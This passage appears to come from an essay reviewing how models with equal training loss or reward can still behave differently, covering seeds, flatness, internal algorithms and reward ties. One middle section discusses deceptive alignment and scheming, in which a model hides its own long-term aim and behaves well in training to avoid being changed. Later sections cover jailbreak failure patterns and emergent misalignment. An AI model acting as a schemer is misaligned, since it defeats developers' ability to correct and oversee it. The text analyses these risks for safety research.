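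The runs still learned different functions. Whether a network recognised either of those two images depended on its seed. Jordan also proves a result by Jiang and colleagues (2021) about how often runs disagree. It assumes that the runs are calibrated as a group, so that, for example, about 30% of the images that 30% of runs label "cat" are cats. Two runs then disagree as often as a single run makes errors. At 94.42% accuracy, that is about 560 of the 10,000 test images. These disagreements cancel out in the average, so a developer who cares about average accuracy can ignore them, but they matter to someone who depends on the answer for one image.

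Errors on different inputs do not cancel out on HANS. Jordan shows that the variance of a model's true error rate across training runs equals the average covariance between its errors on two randomly chosen inputs. Ordinary photographs are hard for different reasons, so this covariance is close to zero. But a model that ignores word order gets nearly all the swapped sentences wrong. Mean accuracy on these sentences was 19%. If the errors were independent, the standard deviation would be at most 4 points with as few as 100 sentences, but it was 17 points.

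Jordan found the same contrast in images. Across 1,000 ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet, the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on the validation images and 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object. The cause of this difference is still unknown. D'Amour and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion by comparing the spread in accuracy between models with the spread expected if errors were distributed randomly among the models. The spread on ImageNet was consistent with chance, but the spread on ObjectNet was too large to be due to chance.

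Average accuracy varies more between runs when training is short or unstable. After only four epochs on CIFAR-10, the true accuracy of Jordan's networks still varied by about 0.52 points. Jordan also fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a small paraphrase dataset. The estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one, whose training is known to be unstable. So it can be worth fine-tuning the larger model several times and keeping the best result.

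### Language models with the same pretraining loss

The experiments so far compared models with equal accuracy. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, compared models with equal loss and tested how well they could learn further tasks. They generated artificial text from sources whose probabilities they could calculate. The sources were a random grammar that builds sentences as trees, a hidden Markov model (which produces each word from a hidden state that changes from word to word), and OPT, an existing language model. From the probabilities, they could compute the lowest loss that any model could reach, which was 3.196 for the grammar. They could also generate as much text as they needed, so training did not rely on a fixed set of text that the models could memorise.

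The models learned to predict a missing word from the rest of its sentence. In most of the tests, Liu, Xie and colleagues then froze the network and trained only a linear classifier on its internal representations. This linear probe measures how easily such a classifier can extract particular information from the network. For the grammar, the classifier had to identify one of 50 hidden symbols in the sentence's parse tree.

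In the first of three comparisons, they kept training after the pretraining loss had levelled off, and accuracy on the further tasks continued to rise. With SGD, it rose by 1.6 percentage points on the grammar data and 4.0 on the hidden Markov data.

For the second comparison, they trained one model normally with AdamW and another with an added adversarial objective. The adversarial method repeatedly fits a linear classifier to part of the data for the further task, then changes the network so that the classifier does badly on the rest. The table shows the results for networks with 235 million weights. Tasks A and B are to identify the symbols that cover a whole sentence and half a sentence, respectively. The "lookup table" is a hypothetical model whose internal representation of a word is only the exact list of probabilities for that position.

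| Model | Pretraining loss | Task A accuracy (%) | Task B accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9 | 49.2 |
| Adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2 | 39.7 |

The two trained models' losses differ by 0.002, well below the standard deviation of about 0.008 that changing only the random seed produced in a language model of similar size. The lookup table has the lowest possible loss but the worst results, so predicting words perfectly is not enough to make a model useful for other tasks.

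The third comparison was between larger and smaller models with almost the same loss. The larger models were more accurate by 6.9 points on the grammar data, 4.5 on the hidden Markov data and 2.0 on the OPT data. Liu, Xie and colleagues also compressed every representation to 512 numbers, in case the larger models did better because they gave the linear classifier more numbers to work with. This made no difference to the results.

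Near the minimum, the excess loss equals the average KL divergence between the true probabilities and the model's. This divergence was only about 0.01 for both trained models, so they made nearly the same predictions on the training distribution. They differed in how they represented sentences internally, and this difference appeared only when someone trained a classifier on those representations.

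### The flatness explanation

Liu, Xie and colleagues explain these gaps by flatness, which they measure as the sum of the curvatures of the pretraining loss. A smaller sum means a flatter solution. In the adversarial comparison, the ordinary model had a sum of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7% on a third task, while the adversarial model had a sum of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2%. As they increased the size of the models trained on the grammar, the sum fell from 19.8 to 12.6 and accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%.

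They also prove that SGD tends to reduce this sum in language modelling. The modified loss for SGD contains a penalty on V, the variance of the gradient between examples. When a model predicts the exact probabilities, V equals the sum of the curvatures. Take a word with two possible values, the first of which is correct 80% of the time, and a model that gives it probability 0.8. The derivative of the loss with respect to the model's log-odds is −0.2 when the first value occurs and 0.8 when the second does. Its average square is

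0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16

which is also the curvature, p(1 − p). Since this noise persists at the minima, SGD keeps drifting along them towards flatter ones. In the linear networks of Xu and colleagues, uneven label noise broke this match between noise and curvature, which is why SGD could drift towards sharper solutions there.

Singh and colleagues found that flatness can be misleading when a model becomes flatter just by making more confident predictions. Models near the lowest possible loss all output nearly the same probabilities, so this isn't a problem here.

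Liu, Xie and colleagues link flatness to useful representations with a theorem about a toy language. Each sentence in the language is a string with equal numbers of left and right brackets, and the model must predict a hidden bracket. A small transformer can do this with two neurons that compute the difference between the numbers of left and right brackets. It can also use many random neurons whose contributions partly cancel, but this cancellation raises the curvature, so the flattest solution is one that computes the difference. They prove that the flattest solution also transfers to a new task, which is to compute the difference for any string of brackets. After the last layer has fitted n examples of that task, the model is exactly right with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ.

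The explanation has several gaps. The theorem about SGD assumes a vanishingly small learning rate and a model that starts at a perfect minimum, but most of the networks in the experiments were trained with AdamW. Flatness and accuracy are only correlated in those networks, and the adversarial objective may have damaged the representations and raised the curvature separately. To compare models of different sizes, Liu, Xie and colleagues had to treat each small model as a large one with duplicated weights. They used artificial data in all three comparisons because real text is too complex for them to train a model to the lowest possible loss on it. They leave tests on unfamiliar kinds of text to later work.

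The adversarial comparison shows that a poor solution exists at practically the same loss, and that ordinary training avoided it. But the adversarial method found that solution using labels from the further task, so we can infer little from the size of the gap about how much ordinary runs would differ from each other.

### Seeds that diverge while the loss falls

*PolyPythias* (2025) examines how much language models trained on real text vary with the random seed. It adds 45 pretraining runs to Pythia, a family of open models, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. It compares the runs' benchmark performance, internal representations and training dynamics, and concludes that language modelling is largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions.

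*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the probabilities that these models give to each possible next token. It measures the average KL divergence between pairs of seeds at many points in training, using five seeds per model size and a sample of 4,662 tokens from held-out text.

The models start with nearly uniform probabilities. Between about step 16 and step 256 they become much more alike, because they all learn how common each token is. They then quickly become less alike until about step 2,000, because they begin to use the context in different ways. After that they slowly become more alike again. The larger models do this faster, while the smallest end up about as different from one another as they were at the start.

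The loss falls throughout, even while the divergence between the models grows. For example, suppose two tokens are equally likely to come next, and two models both give them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Each model has a loss of 1.20, and the divergence between them is zero. If one model later gives 0.7 and 0.3 and the other gives 0.3 and 0.7, each model's loss falls to 0.78, but the divergence rises to 0.34. The models must agree only when both approach the true probabilities.

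Agreement also varied widely between kinds of word. The models agreed well on common tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of", but less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they ended training further apart than they began. This fits the pattern in image classifiers, where average performance is stable but predictions on particular inputs vary. Fehlauer and colleagues didn't match the losses of individual runs, although the runs at each size had the same architecture and number of steps. The trend with size suggests that seeds may matter less for the average prediction of much larger models, but a model with 410 million weights is far too small to settle that.

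### Choosing an optimiser for fine-tuning

Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, varied the optimiser instead of the seed to study how much a language model forgets during fine-tuning. They pretrained one copy of GPT-2-small with AdamW and one with Muon, then fine-tuned each with different optimisers on mathematics, instructions or code. They measured learning by the loss on held-out examples of the new task, and forgetting by the loss on text like the pretraining data.

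A run with smaller steps usually learns less and forgets less, so a fair comparison has to account for the learning rate. Liu, Wang and Zhang therefore tried many learning rates, saved the model at several points in each run, and compared the least forgetting each optimiser achieved at a given loss on the new task. On all three tasks, the model forgot least when it was trained with the same optimiser as in pretraining, whether that was AdamW or Muon. With plain SGD, the model could learn the new tasks reasonably well but forgot much more. AdamW also did best on Llama-2-7B, a seven-billion-weight model pretrained with AdamW.

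The models in these comparisons start from the same pretrained weights and reach the same loss on the new task, so the comparisons show that the optimiser affects what else changes when a model learns something. In the GPT-2 experiments, every LoRA model also had a fully fine-tuned counterpart that learned at least as much and forgot less, usually trained at a lower learning rate than the best one for learning the new task. This contradicts the common belief that training only LoRA's added weights causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning.

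The proposed explanation is that each optimiser leaves its own pattern of active inputs in the network. In models trained with AdamW, each layer's inputs have more values close to zero than in models trained with Muon. Changing a weight affects the output on old text only when the input it multiplies is active, so this pattern determines which changes cause forgetting. Liu, Wang and Zhang argue that the original optimiser makes changes that fit the pattern it created, but they prove this only under simplifying assumptions.

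The model pretrained with Muon had a lower pretraining loss than the one pretrained with AdamW (2.974 against 3.010), so differences between them could reflect the loss as well as the optimiser. Muon's advantage could disappear after fine-tuning on mathematics. A synthetic experiment suggested that Muon memorises examples more readily and may be slower to pick up patterns from small datasets.

### Different algorithms for the same sums

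Two networks can also give the same answers by different internal methods. The best-known case is modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a 12-hour clock, so 8 + 6 = 2. Earlier work found that a small transformer learns this task by placing the numbers around a circle and adding their angles. On the clock, 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. These add up to 420 degrees, which is the same direction as 60 degrees, the position of 2.

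Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that similar networks often use another method. These networks take the point halfway between the two numbers' positions on the circle instead of adding their angles. For 8 and 6, the halfway point lies in the direction of 210 degrees, and doubling that angle also gives 420. Halfway points for other pairs with the same sum lie in this direction or the opposite one, and doubling either angle gives the same direction. They call the first method the Clock and the second the Pizza, because the second divides the circle into slices.

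The Pizza method has a weakness. If two numbers lie on opposite sides of the circle, the halfway point is at the centre and has no direction. The strength of the signal is proportional to

|cos(d/2)|

where d is the angle between the numbers. The network gets around this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is closer together on another. In the Clock method, the signal doesn't depend on d. Two networks can therefore both be right about every sum and still differ in how confident they are about particular ones.

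The method a network learned depended on its width and on the strength of its attention (the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different positions). Small changes in these settings could abruptly switch the method learned. Many networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza method in parallel, and some used more complicated solutions. Because the experiment varied the architecture, it doesn't isolate the effect of the optimiser or the seed on which method a given network learns.

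How different the Clock and Pizza methods are depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, which reconstructs a number from its remainders. For example, 2 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and by 4. The networks do something similar but approximate. In one network that used the Pizza method for sums modulo 59, a group of neurons responded to numbers spaced about four apart. Such a group narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and combining several groups leaves one. The paper found the same structure in a network that used the Clock method. It also found that Pizza neurons looked almost identical to simpler neurons once the numbers were reordered.

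There are only 3,481 pairs of numbers to add modulo 59, so one can test a network on every possible input. Two networks that answer all of them correctly behave identically on the task, whatever their internal methods. A language model has far too many possible inputs for such a test, so two models that use different methods but give the same answers on familiar text could still give different answers on other text. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied the attention heads that the smallest Pythia model uses to tell apart the meanings of ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", and reported that the pattern of specialisation differs between seeds. Some of that variation may be reordering, since heads in the same layer can swap places without changing the model's outputs.

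## Equal loss and safety-relevant behaviour

The two cow classifiers respond to different features of a photograph, and some AI safety researchers worry that AI systems could differ similarly in their aims. Suppose developers train a system to carry out instructions honestly. Training might produce a system with that aim, or one with an unrelated long-term aim that behaves well in training because it expects to benefit, for example by reaching deployment with its aim unchanged. If both give the same outputs on every training example, their training losses are equal, and a held-out test that resembles training wouldn't distinguish them either. Yet they could act very differently once the second had a chance to pursue its own aim.

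Hubinger calls the second case deceptive alignment (*How likely is deceptive alignment?*, 2022), and Carlsmith calls such a system a schemer (*Scheming AIs*, 2023). Hubinger argues that the implicit bias of training determines which of the two systems developers get, since both behave identically in training.

Hubinger assumes training so varied that a model can do well only if it fully understands what its developers want. Three kinds of model could then do equally well. An internally aligned model has the intended aim in its weights. A corrigibly aligned model aims at whatever its developers want and works out what that is from its knowledge of the world. A deceptively aligned model also works out what its developers want, but acts on it only to serve an aim of its own.

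### Path dependence

The likelihood of each kind may depend on how path-dependent training is. If path dependence is high, separate runs can end at very different models, because early differences affect what a network learns next. Hubinger's evidence for high path dependence includes the 100 copies of BERT that generalised differently, and reinforcement learning runs in which the same set-up sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. If path dependence is low, similar runs reach roughly the same simple solution. His evidence for this includes Mingard and colleagues' comparison of SGD with random sampling, and "grokking", in which a network does badly on an arithmetic task for a long time and then learns the exact method. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence but thought deception was the more likely outcome either way.

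With high path dependence, the outcome depends on how many changes each kind of model requires and how much each change improves performance. Early in training, a model learns proxies, rough substitutes for the intended aim. As it learns more about the world, it comes to understand what the developers want better than its proxies capture it. Perfecting the proxies would take many small changes with diminishing returns, and so would teaching the model exactly whose wishes to follow. But if a proxy becomes a long-term aim, the model can infer that doing well in training serves this aim and immediately act on everything it knows about the training objective. Hubinger expects gradient descent to produce this kind of model because doing so takes few changes and improves performance a lot. From then on, the content of the aim has no effect on the loss, so the gradient doesn't change it.

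With low path dependence, Hubinger compares the three kinds of model by simplicity and speed. All three need the same world knowledge and planning ability, so they differ mainly in how much information their aims take to specify. The aligned models need a complicated aim or a reliable way of finding it, while the deceptive model can have a very simple one. The deceptive model is slower because it has to work out why it should behave well before doing so. Hubinger thinks speed matters less than simplicity, partly because networks barely large enough to fit their data tend to generalise badly, which suggests that a strong preference for less computation would hurt performance.

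The strength of the bias is unknown. A bias of 10 bits would make deception about 1,000 times as likely as the alternative, and Hubinger thinks modest changes to training might overcome that. With a bias of 10,000 bits, the ratio would be a number with about 3,000 digits.

### Doubts about the premises

Gradient descent may not be able to take the short route to deception. SGD changes the weights in small steps, and Carlsmith questions whether each step towards a long-term aim would improve performance before the whole strategy is in place. A model's aims may also be a mix of habits and rules of thumb, with no separate part that training could alter to redirect the rest. Carlsmith takes these objections seriously but doesn't think they rule deception out, and compares them to the mistaken intuition that eyes could not have evolved. Training also works against a long-term aim whenever that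 aim leads the model to give up reward now for a later benefit.

A deceptive model's aim may not be stable either. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with pointing out that if many aims lead to the same good behaviour, the model's aim could drift from one to another without affecting performance. The drift that SGD noise causes in the identity task makes this more plausible, but only by analogy, because that drift left the function unchanged. A model that behaves well to protect its aim would have less reason to do so if the aim could drift anyway.

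The advantage of a simple aim may be small. Carlsmith imagines a model with a trillion weights that uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes a million weights, or a millionth of the network. He adds that even this overstates the saving, because a schemer also has to understand the intended aim. The kinds of model differ only in which part of their knowledge guides their actions.

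Treating path dependence as a single property that training either has or lacks is also misleading. Carlsmith avoids the term because it combines several distinct ideas. In the BERT experiment, the seed strongly affected some kinds of error and hardly affected others, which supports this caution. Mingard and colleagues' evidence for low path dependence is limited because they compared networks only on ordinary test images, where an aligned model and a schemer would agree.

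### Counting solutions

Another argument for expecting schemers ignores the route SGD takes through training. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific aim to do well in training, whereas a schemer could have almost any long-term aim, such as making as many paperclips as possible. More possible schemers than non-schemers would therefore do well in training, so SGD will probably find a schemer. Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and doubts its last step, because SGD might favour one kind of model regardless of how many there are of each. Similarly, someone who prefers Mexican food may choose a Mexican restaurant even in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one.

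Even an enormous ratio might not matter much. Suppose, as in Carlsmith's made-up example, that schemers' aims outnumber the others by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1, or about 10³⁰ to 1. If a single gradient step can halve the range of possible aims, 100 steps are enough to overcome the ratio, and a very large training run may have a million. Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version of the argument, in which scheming deserves substantial weight because many different aims would lead to it and he is unsure which aims SGD favours.

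Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalise. In one of their examples, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions that fit all the training problems has about 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions fail on new problems, yet trained networks generalise. Belrose and Pope also cite networks that Goldstein and colleagues trained to do badly on new data. These networks fit the training data almost perfectly but got less than 53% of new examples right, where guessing would get 50%. Ordinary SGD found a solution that got 98.5% right.

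In comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, defenders of the counting argument replied that simple functions correspond to more settings of the weights. Counting weights instead of functions therefore predicts that networks will generalise, as in Madhow and Wang's theorem. This reply supports counting as a method, but it doesn't establish the conclusion about schemers. Someone would still have to estimate what share of the low-loss weights belongs to schemers. Experiments on the size of the starting weights also showed that SGD's chance of finding particular solutions doesn't depend only on their volume.

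The success of neural networks on held-out data doesn't refute the argument either. A network that only memorises its training data fails a held-out test, so a long record of good results is strong evidence against memorisation. It is much weaker evidence against scheming, because a schemer would also pass. Belrose and Pope have other reasons for doubt, including that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply at a subtle sign that it could get away with something. But this evidence doesn't justify an estimate as low as theirs, which puts the chance of scheming arising by itself at perhaps 0.1% or less.

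### Refusals in 150 models

Simpler kinds of safety behaviour are easier to test than hidden aims. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested whether models trained in the same way fail to refuse the same harmful requests. They started from 75 existing models with one billion weights, each pretrained on 100 billion tokens. The models covered 25 data recipes (ways of selecting and mixing the pretraining text), with three pretraining seeds per recipe. Two copies of each model then received the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy, which produced 150 models.

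Chang and colleagues then tested every model on 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which are harmful requests worded to get around safety training. They sampled 20 responses to each prompt, and a classifier judged which responses were refusals. This gave each model a failure rate for every prompt. They calculated the correlation between the failure rates of every pair of models, correcting for the noise from taking only 20 samples per prompt. The last column of the table gives the percentage chance that a prompt on which one model fails at least 90% of the time also makes the other fail at least that often.

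| What the two models share | Correlation | Shared reliable failures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe and pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0 |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 | 60.9 |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7 |

A new pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and a new data recipe lowered it by only another 0.032. The order was the same for all 25 recipes. Chang and colleagues also found the gap between the first two rows in models with 150 million and 300 million weights, and with different safety data, but they checked these on only one recipe. The pattern of failures was enough to match a model to its copy among all 75 pretraining runs every time, and 98% of the time with just 50 random prompts.

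The practical differences are smaller. On the 10% of prompts that most often defeated one model, a model from another run of the same recipe failed only about 7% less often. The models agree partly because they all tend to refuse the plainest requests and fail on the strongest prompts. For 1,212 of the prompts, Chang and colleagues could estimate and remove the average effects of the request and of the wording around it. The difference between the correlation for copies of one run and the correlation for separate runs then rose from 0.210 to 0.525.

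The classifier missed many refusals. Its labels gave an average failure rate of 53%, which an audit lowered to 28%. To check whether these errors had created the result, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models by hand. The difference in correlation between copies and separate runs was 0.156 with their labels and 0.203 with the classifier's labels for the same responses. The 95% interval for the human-labelled difference is 0.036 to 0.294, so the effect seems real but its size is uncertain.

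### Repeating a run from the same seed

Chang and colleagues also repeated one pretraining run twice from its original seed, with the same starting weights and data order. The two new runs could differ from each other only through tiny variations in how graphics processors do the same calculation. Models from the three runs correlated at 0.844, much closer to the 0.814 for different seeds of that recipe than to the 0.985 for copies of a single run. Models from runs that shared only the starting weights or only the data order correlated at 0.822, compared with 0.823 for runs that shared neither. This is consistent with Kwok and colleagues' finding that changing one weight at the start can send a run to a different solution.

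In Hubinger's terms, path dependence was high in pretraining, at least for which prompts defeat a model, but low in safety training, where reordering the examples barely changed the pattern. In McCoy and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, changing only the fine-tuning seed produced very different models. Which stage matters may depend on the model and the behaviour. The reruns all came from one seed of one recipe, so the exact figures might not hold elsewhere.

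The data recipe mattered more for how often a model failed overall. It accounted for 49% of the variance in the failure rate, compared with 32% for the pretraining run within a recipe and 19% for the order of the safety training. These shares are imprecise, and the 95% interval for the data recipe's share runs from 12% to 70%. Two models with similar overall failure rates can still fail on different prompts.

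Chang and colleagues matched the models' size, the number of training tokens and, within a recipe, the data, but not pretraining loss. Strictly, then, the experiment compares models trained the same way, not models with equal loss. Runs that differ only in their seed usually have similar losses, though, and a small difference in loss is unlikely to explain why each run has its own pattern of failures. Comparisons between recipes are less well matched on loss, because some kinds of text are harder to predict than others.

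### Emergent misalignment

More than one rule can also fit the same fine-tuning data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on insecure code and found that it could then give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. A model that wrote insecure code but otherwise behaved well could fit the training data just as closely, so the training loss doesn't explain why the model gives harmful answers elsewhere.

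In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to find better-behaved solutions by changing the learning-rate schedule. They used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model, on risky financial advice. Some schedules lowered the learning rate smoothly, while others raised and lowered it repeatedly. Another language model then scored the fine-tuned models' answers to new questions on how well they fitted human values, from 0 to 100.

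Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower training loss and a better score than the other. The table gives the largest score difference among such pairs for two sets of questions.

| Number of questions | General user questions | Harmfulness questions |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 9.9 | 14.4 |
| 50 | 7.0 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| 200 | 4.1 | – |
| 320 | – | 1.5 |

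The differences shrank as the number of questions grew, which suggests that most of the apparent advantage was noise. Runs with lower training loss generally behaved worse, and on the 320 harmfulness questions the correlation between loss and score was 0.84. No schedule gave clearly better behaviour at a similar or lower loss.

This shows that the schedules made little difference, but a better solution could still exist. All the runs started from the same model and trained the same kind of added weights on the same data. Schedules that repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate had very similar loss curves at the same learning rate. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the runs may all have reached one minimum, or different minima that share the problem. Varying the schedule is a weak way to search for a better solution. Goldstein's group found bad solutions by changing the loss, and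 Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas by changing the starting weights. A stronger test would add a term to the loss that rewards good behaviour on other topics, then check whether the model still fits the financial advice equally well.

Zhang and colleagues cite evidence from Soligo and colleagues (2026) that a narrow solution is possible but that training reaches the broad one much more easily. That would be an implicit bias with direct consequences for safety. The model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning also predicted 20–50% of the variation in scores between questions after fine-tuning. This fits Chang and colleagues' finding that models inherit much of their pattern of failures from pretraining.

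It is unclear how robust emergent misalignment is. Zhang and colleagues found some misalignment even after fine-tuning on the highest-voted answers to chemistry questions, though the most down-voted answers caused more. Part of the effect may therefore come from the model losing its earlier safety training, whatever the new data contain.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-weight model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first stage reproduced emergent misalignment. About 40 safe examples then seemed to remove it, and the model stayed well behaved when the risky advice returned. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. Emergent misalignment also had little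 effect on a standard test of harmful requests, since it mainly changes answers to harmless questions. Someone comparing equal-loss solutions could therefore mistake a change in style, or the effect of which questions were chosen, for a difference in values.

### Testing one checkpoint

Testing a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a model's weights, measures how that checkpoint behaves on the tested inputs. Developers who deploy the same checkpoint can use the result without a theory of SGD. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, the results also carried over fairly well to a model with the same pretraining and reordered safety training, but less well to a model from a new pretraining run. The most effective of 91 types of jailbreak on one model was also the most effective on a model with the same pretraining in 67% of cases, but on a model from another run of the same recipe in only 27%.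 A developer who pretrains a model again on the same data should therefore repeat the safety tests.

One checkpoint is also weak evidence about the data it was trained on. Chang and colleagues compared pairs of data recipes using one model from each, and 23.4% of these comparisons reversed the order given by the six-model averages. As an estimate of its recipe's average, a single model's failure rate had a standard error of 3.4 percentage points, about as large as the typical difference between recipes. Using three pretraining runs reduced the standard error to 2.0 points, but few developers could afford three runs of a large model. Chang and colleagues cite a project that pretrained ten models of seven billion weights, and each model took about 15,000 A100 GPU-hours.

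A test for scheming has to include a situation in which an aligned model and a schemer would act differently, so testing more checkpoints on ordinary inputs wouldn't help. Hubinger suggests giving models staged opportunities to misbehave, and expects this to expose some early deceptive models but to stop working once models can recognise the test. Retraining a model that fails might make it honest or only more cautious about when to misbehave, and it could pass the same test either way. Hubinger therefore puts more hope in tools for examining a model's internal workings, especially early in training, before the model has any reason to hide its aims.

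## Why equal reward fixes less behaviour than equal loss

Two language models whose loss is close to the lowest possible must give similar probabilities to the next token in ordinary text, but two policies that earn the highest possible reward may have no answer in common. Reinforcement learning usually comes last in a language model's training, so the final objective is often the one that determines less of the model's behaviour.

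### How loss limits disagreement

Let p be the true distribution of answers to an input x, and q the distribution that a model gives. The population loss is the average over inputs of

H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

where H(p) = −Σ p(y) log p(y) is the entropy of the true distribution. The entropy doesn't depend on the model, so a model's excess loss, the amount by which it misses the lowest possible loss, is the average KL divergence. Pinsker's inequality converts this into a limit on the total variation distance between the two distributions:

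TV(p, q) ≤ √(KL(p ‖ q) / 2)

If a model's excess loss is 0.02 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms), its average distance from the true distribution is at most √0.01, or 0.1. A second model with the same excess loss is also within 0.1 of the true distribution on average, so the two models differ by at most 0.2 on average.

Models can come very close to this limit. If two answers are equally likely and one model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 while the other gives 0.4 and 0.6, each model has an excess loss of about 0.02, and the distance between the models is 0.2. The limit is about 0.13 for Liu, Xie and colleagues' ordinary and adversarial models, which had excess losses of 0.008 and 0.010.

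### Why reward does not

For a language model that answers a prompt x with a complete response y, the expected reward is

J(π) = Σ μ(x) π(y | x) r(x, y)

where the sum is over all prompts and responses, μ(x) is the probability of the prompt and r is the reward. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) uses this objective and judges a policy only by how far J falls short of the maximum. J is linear in the policy's probabilities, so moving probability from one response to another with the same reward leaves it unchanged.

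If a prompt has two right answers, a policy that always gives the first and a policy that always gives the second both earn full reward. The distance between these policies is 1, the largest possible. If the training data contained each answer half the time, cross-entropy would rule out both policies, because a model that never gave one of the answers would have infinite loss.

When a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and every prompt has a right answer, the shortfall in reward is the probability of a wrong answer. A shortfall of 0.02 means 2% of answers are wrong, and the policy can divide the other 98% among the right answers in any way.

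The same freedom applies to the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) notes that if the reward depends only on the final answer, any distribution over reasoning texts is optimal as long as the answer is always right. The paper measures drift by the KL divergence from a reference distribution that gives every text some probability, and proves that this divergence is infinite for every optimal policy. But the proof relies on the fact that an optimal policy never gives a wrong answer, so the divergence is infinite even if the policy's reasoning remains perfectly readable.

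These results concern reward alone. Adding the KL penalty common in preference training makes the optimum unique.

### Limits of the comparison

The contrast disappears when a prompt has only one acceptable response, because full reward then determines the response. The contrast also depends on the models being close to the lowest possible loss. Nobody knows the entropy of ordinary text, so we can't tell how close a real language model is to that minimum. At an excess loss of 0.5 nats per token, Pinsker's inequality allows each model to be at a total variation distance of 0.5 from the true distribution, so the two models could be 1 apart, which is the maximum possible distance.

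Small differences also add up over a long output. If the excess loss is 0.02 nats at every token, the divergence over n tokens is 0.02n, and the upper limit on the distance between two models grows to 0.2√n, which reaches 1 after 25 tokens. The models that choose between two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, or the reverse, differ modestly at each step, but someone who counted how often each token appeared in a 100-token output could tell which model wrote it about 98% of the time.

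Finally, neither objective restricts what happens on inputs that never occur in training, such as the cow on the beach.

### Three kinds of freedom in a small grid

In tasks with several steps, policies have more ways to differ. For example, a robot on a three-by-three grid might have to get from the bottom-left corner to the top-right one. It can move up, down, left or right, and each move gives a reward of −1, so the highest possible return is −4.

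The first kind of freedom comes from ties between optimal actions. Six routes take four moves, and all six earn −4. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states the general rule that a policy is optimal if and only if every action it might take is optimal. Where several actions are optimal, the policy can choose among them with any probabilities. Murphy adds that all optimal policies have the same value function, meaning the same expected return from every situation, so we cannot tell them apart by their returns.

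That rule requires good choices everywhere, but a robot's return depends only on the squares it visits. A robot that always goes right twice and then up twice never enters four of the other squares. In those squares its policy could be to walk into a wall forever, and it would still earn −4. Tirinzoni, Pirotta and Lazaric (2021), in *A Fully Problem-Dependent Regret Lower Bound for Finite-Horizon MDPs*, call a policy return-optimal if it earns the highest return from the start, and Bellman-optimal if it chooses an optimal action in every situation. They relate the two by the formula

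shortfall in return = Σ ρ(s, a) Δ(s, a)

where ρ(s, a) is the probability that the policy reaches situation s and takes action a there, and Δ(s, a) is the return lost by taking that action instead of the best one. (In their setting the sum also runs over time steps.) Where ρ is zero, even a disastrous action costs nothing.

The grid has 65,536 policies that assign one fixed move to each of the eight squares before the goal. Only 16 are Bellman-optimal, but 1,536 are return-optimal, because each of the six optimal routes misses four squares, and any of the four possible moves on those squares gives the same return.

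Reward constrains behaviour on rarely visited squares almost as little as on unvisited ones. A move away from the goal lowers the return by 2, because the robot needs another move to recover the distance. If the robot makes this mistake once in 1,000 episodes, its expected return falls by 0.002. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes the more general point that a policy can be nearly optimal at the start and far from optimal later.

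The third kind of freedom is in effects that the reward ignores. Suppose a vase stands on the centre square and breaks if the robot enters. Four of the six shortest routes go through the centre, so 1,024 of the 1,536 return-optimal policies break the vase. A robot that tosses a coin at every tie breaks it half the time. A penalty for breaking the vase would make those four routes suboptimal, but the designer would have to anticipate the breakage to add one.

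If the vase stood on every shortest route, breaking it would earn more reward than going around it, much as relying on surgical ink lowered the skin-lesion classifier's loss. The failure would then have nothing to do with which equal-reward policy training found.

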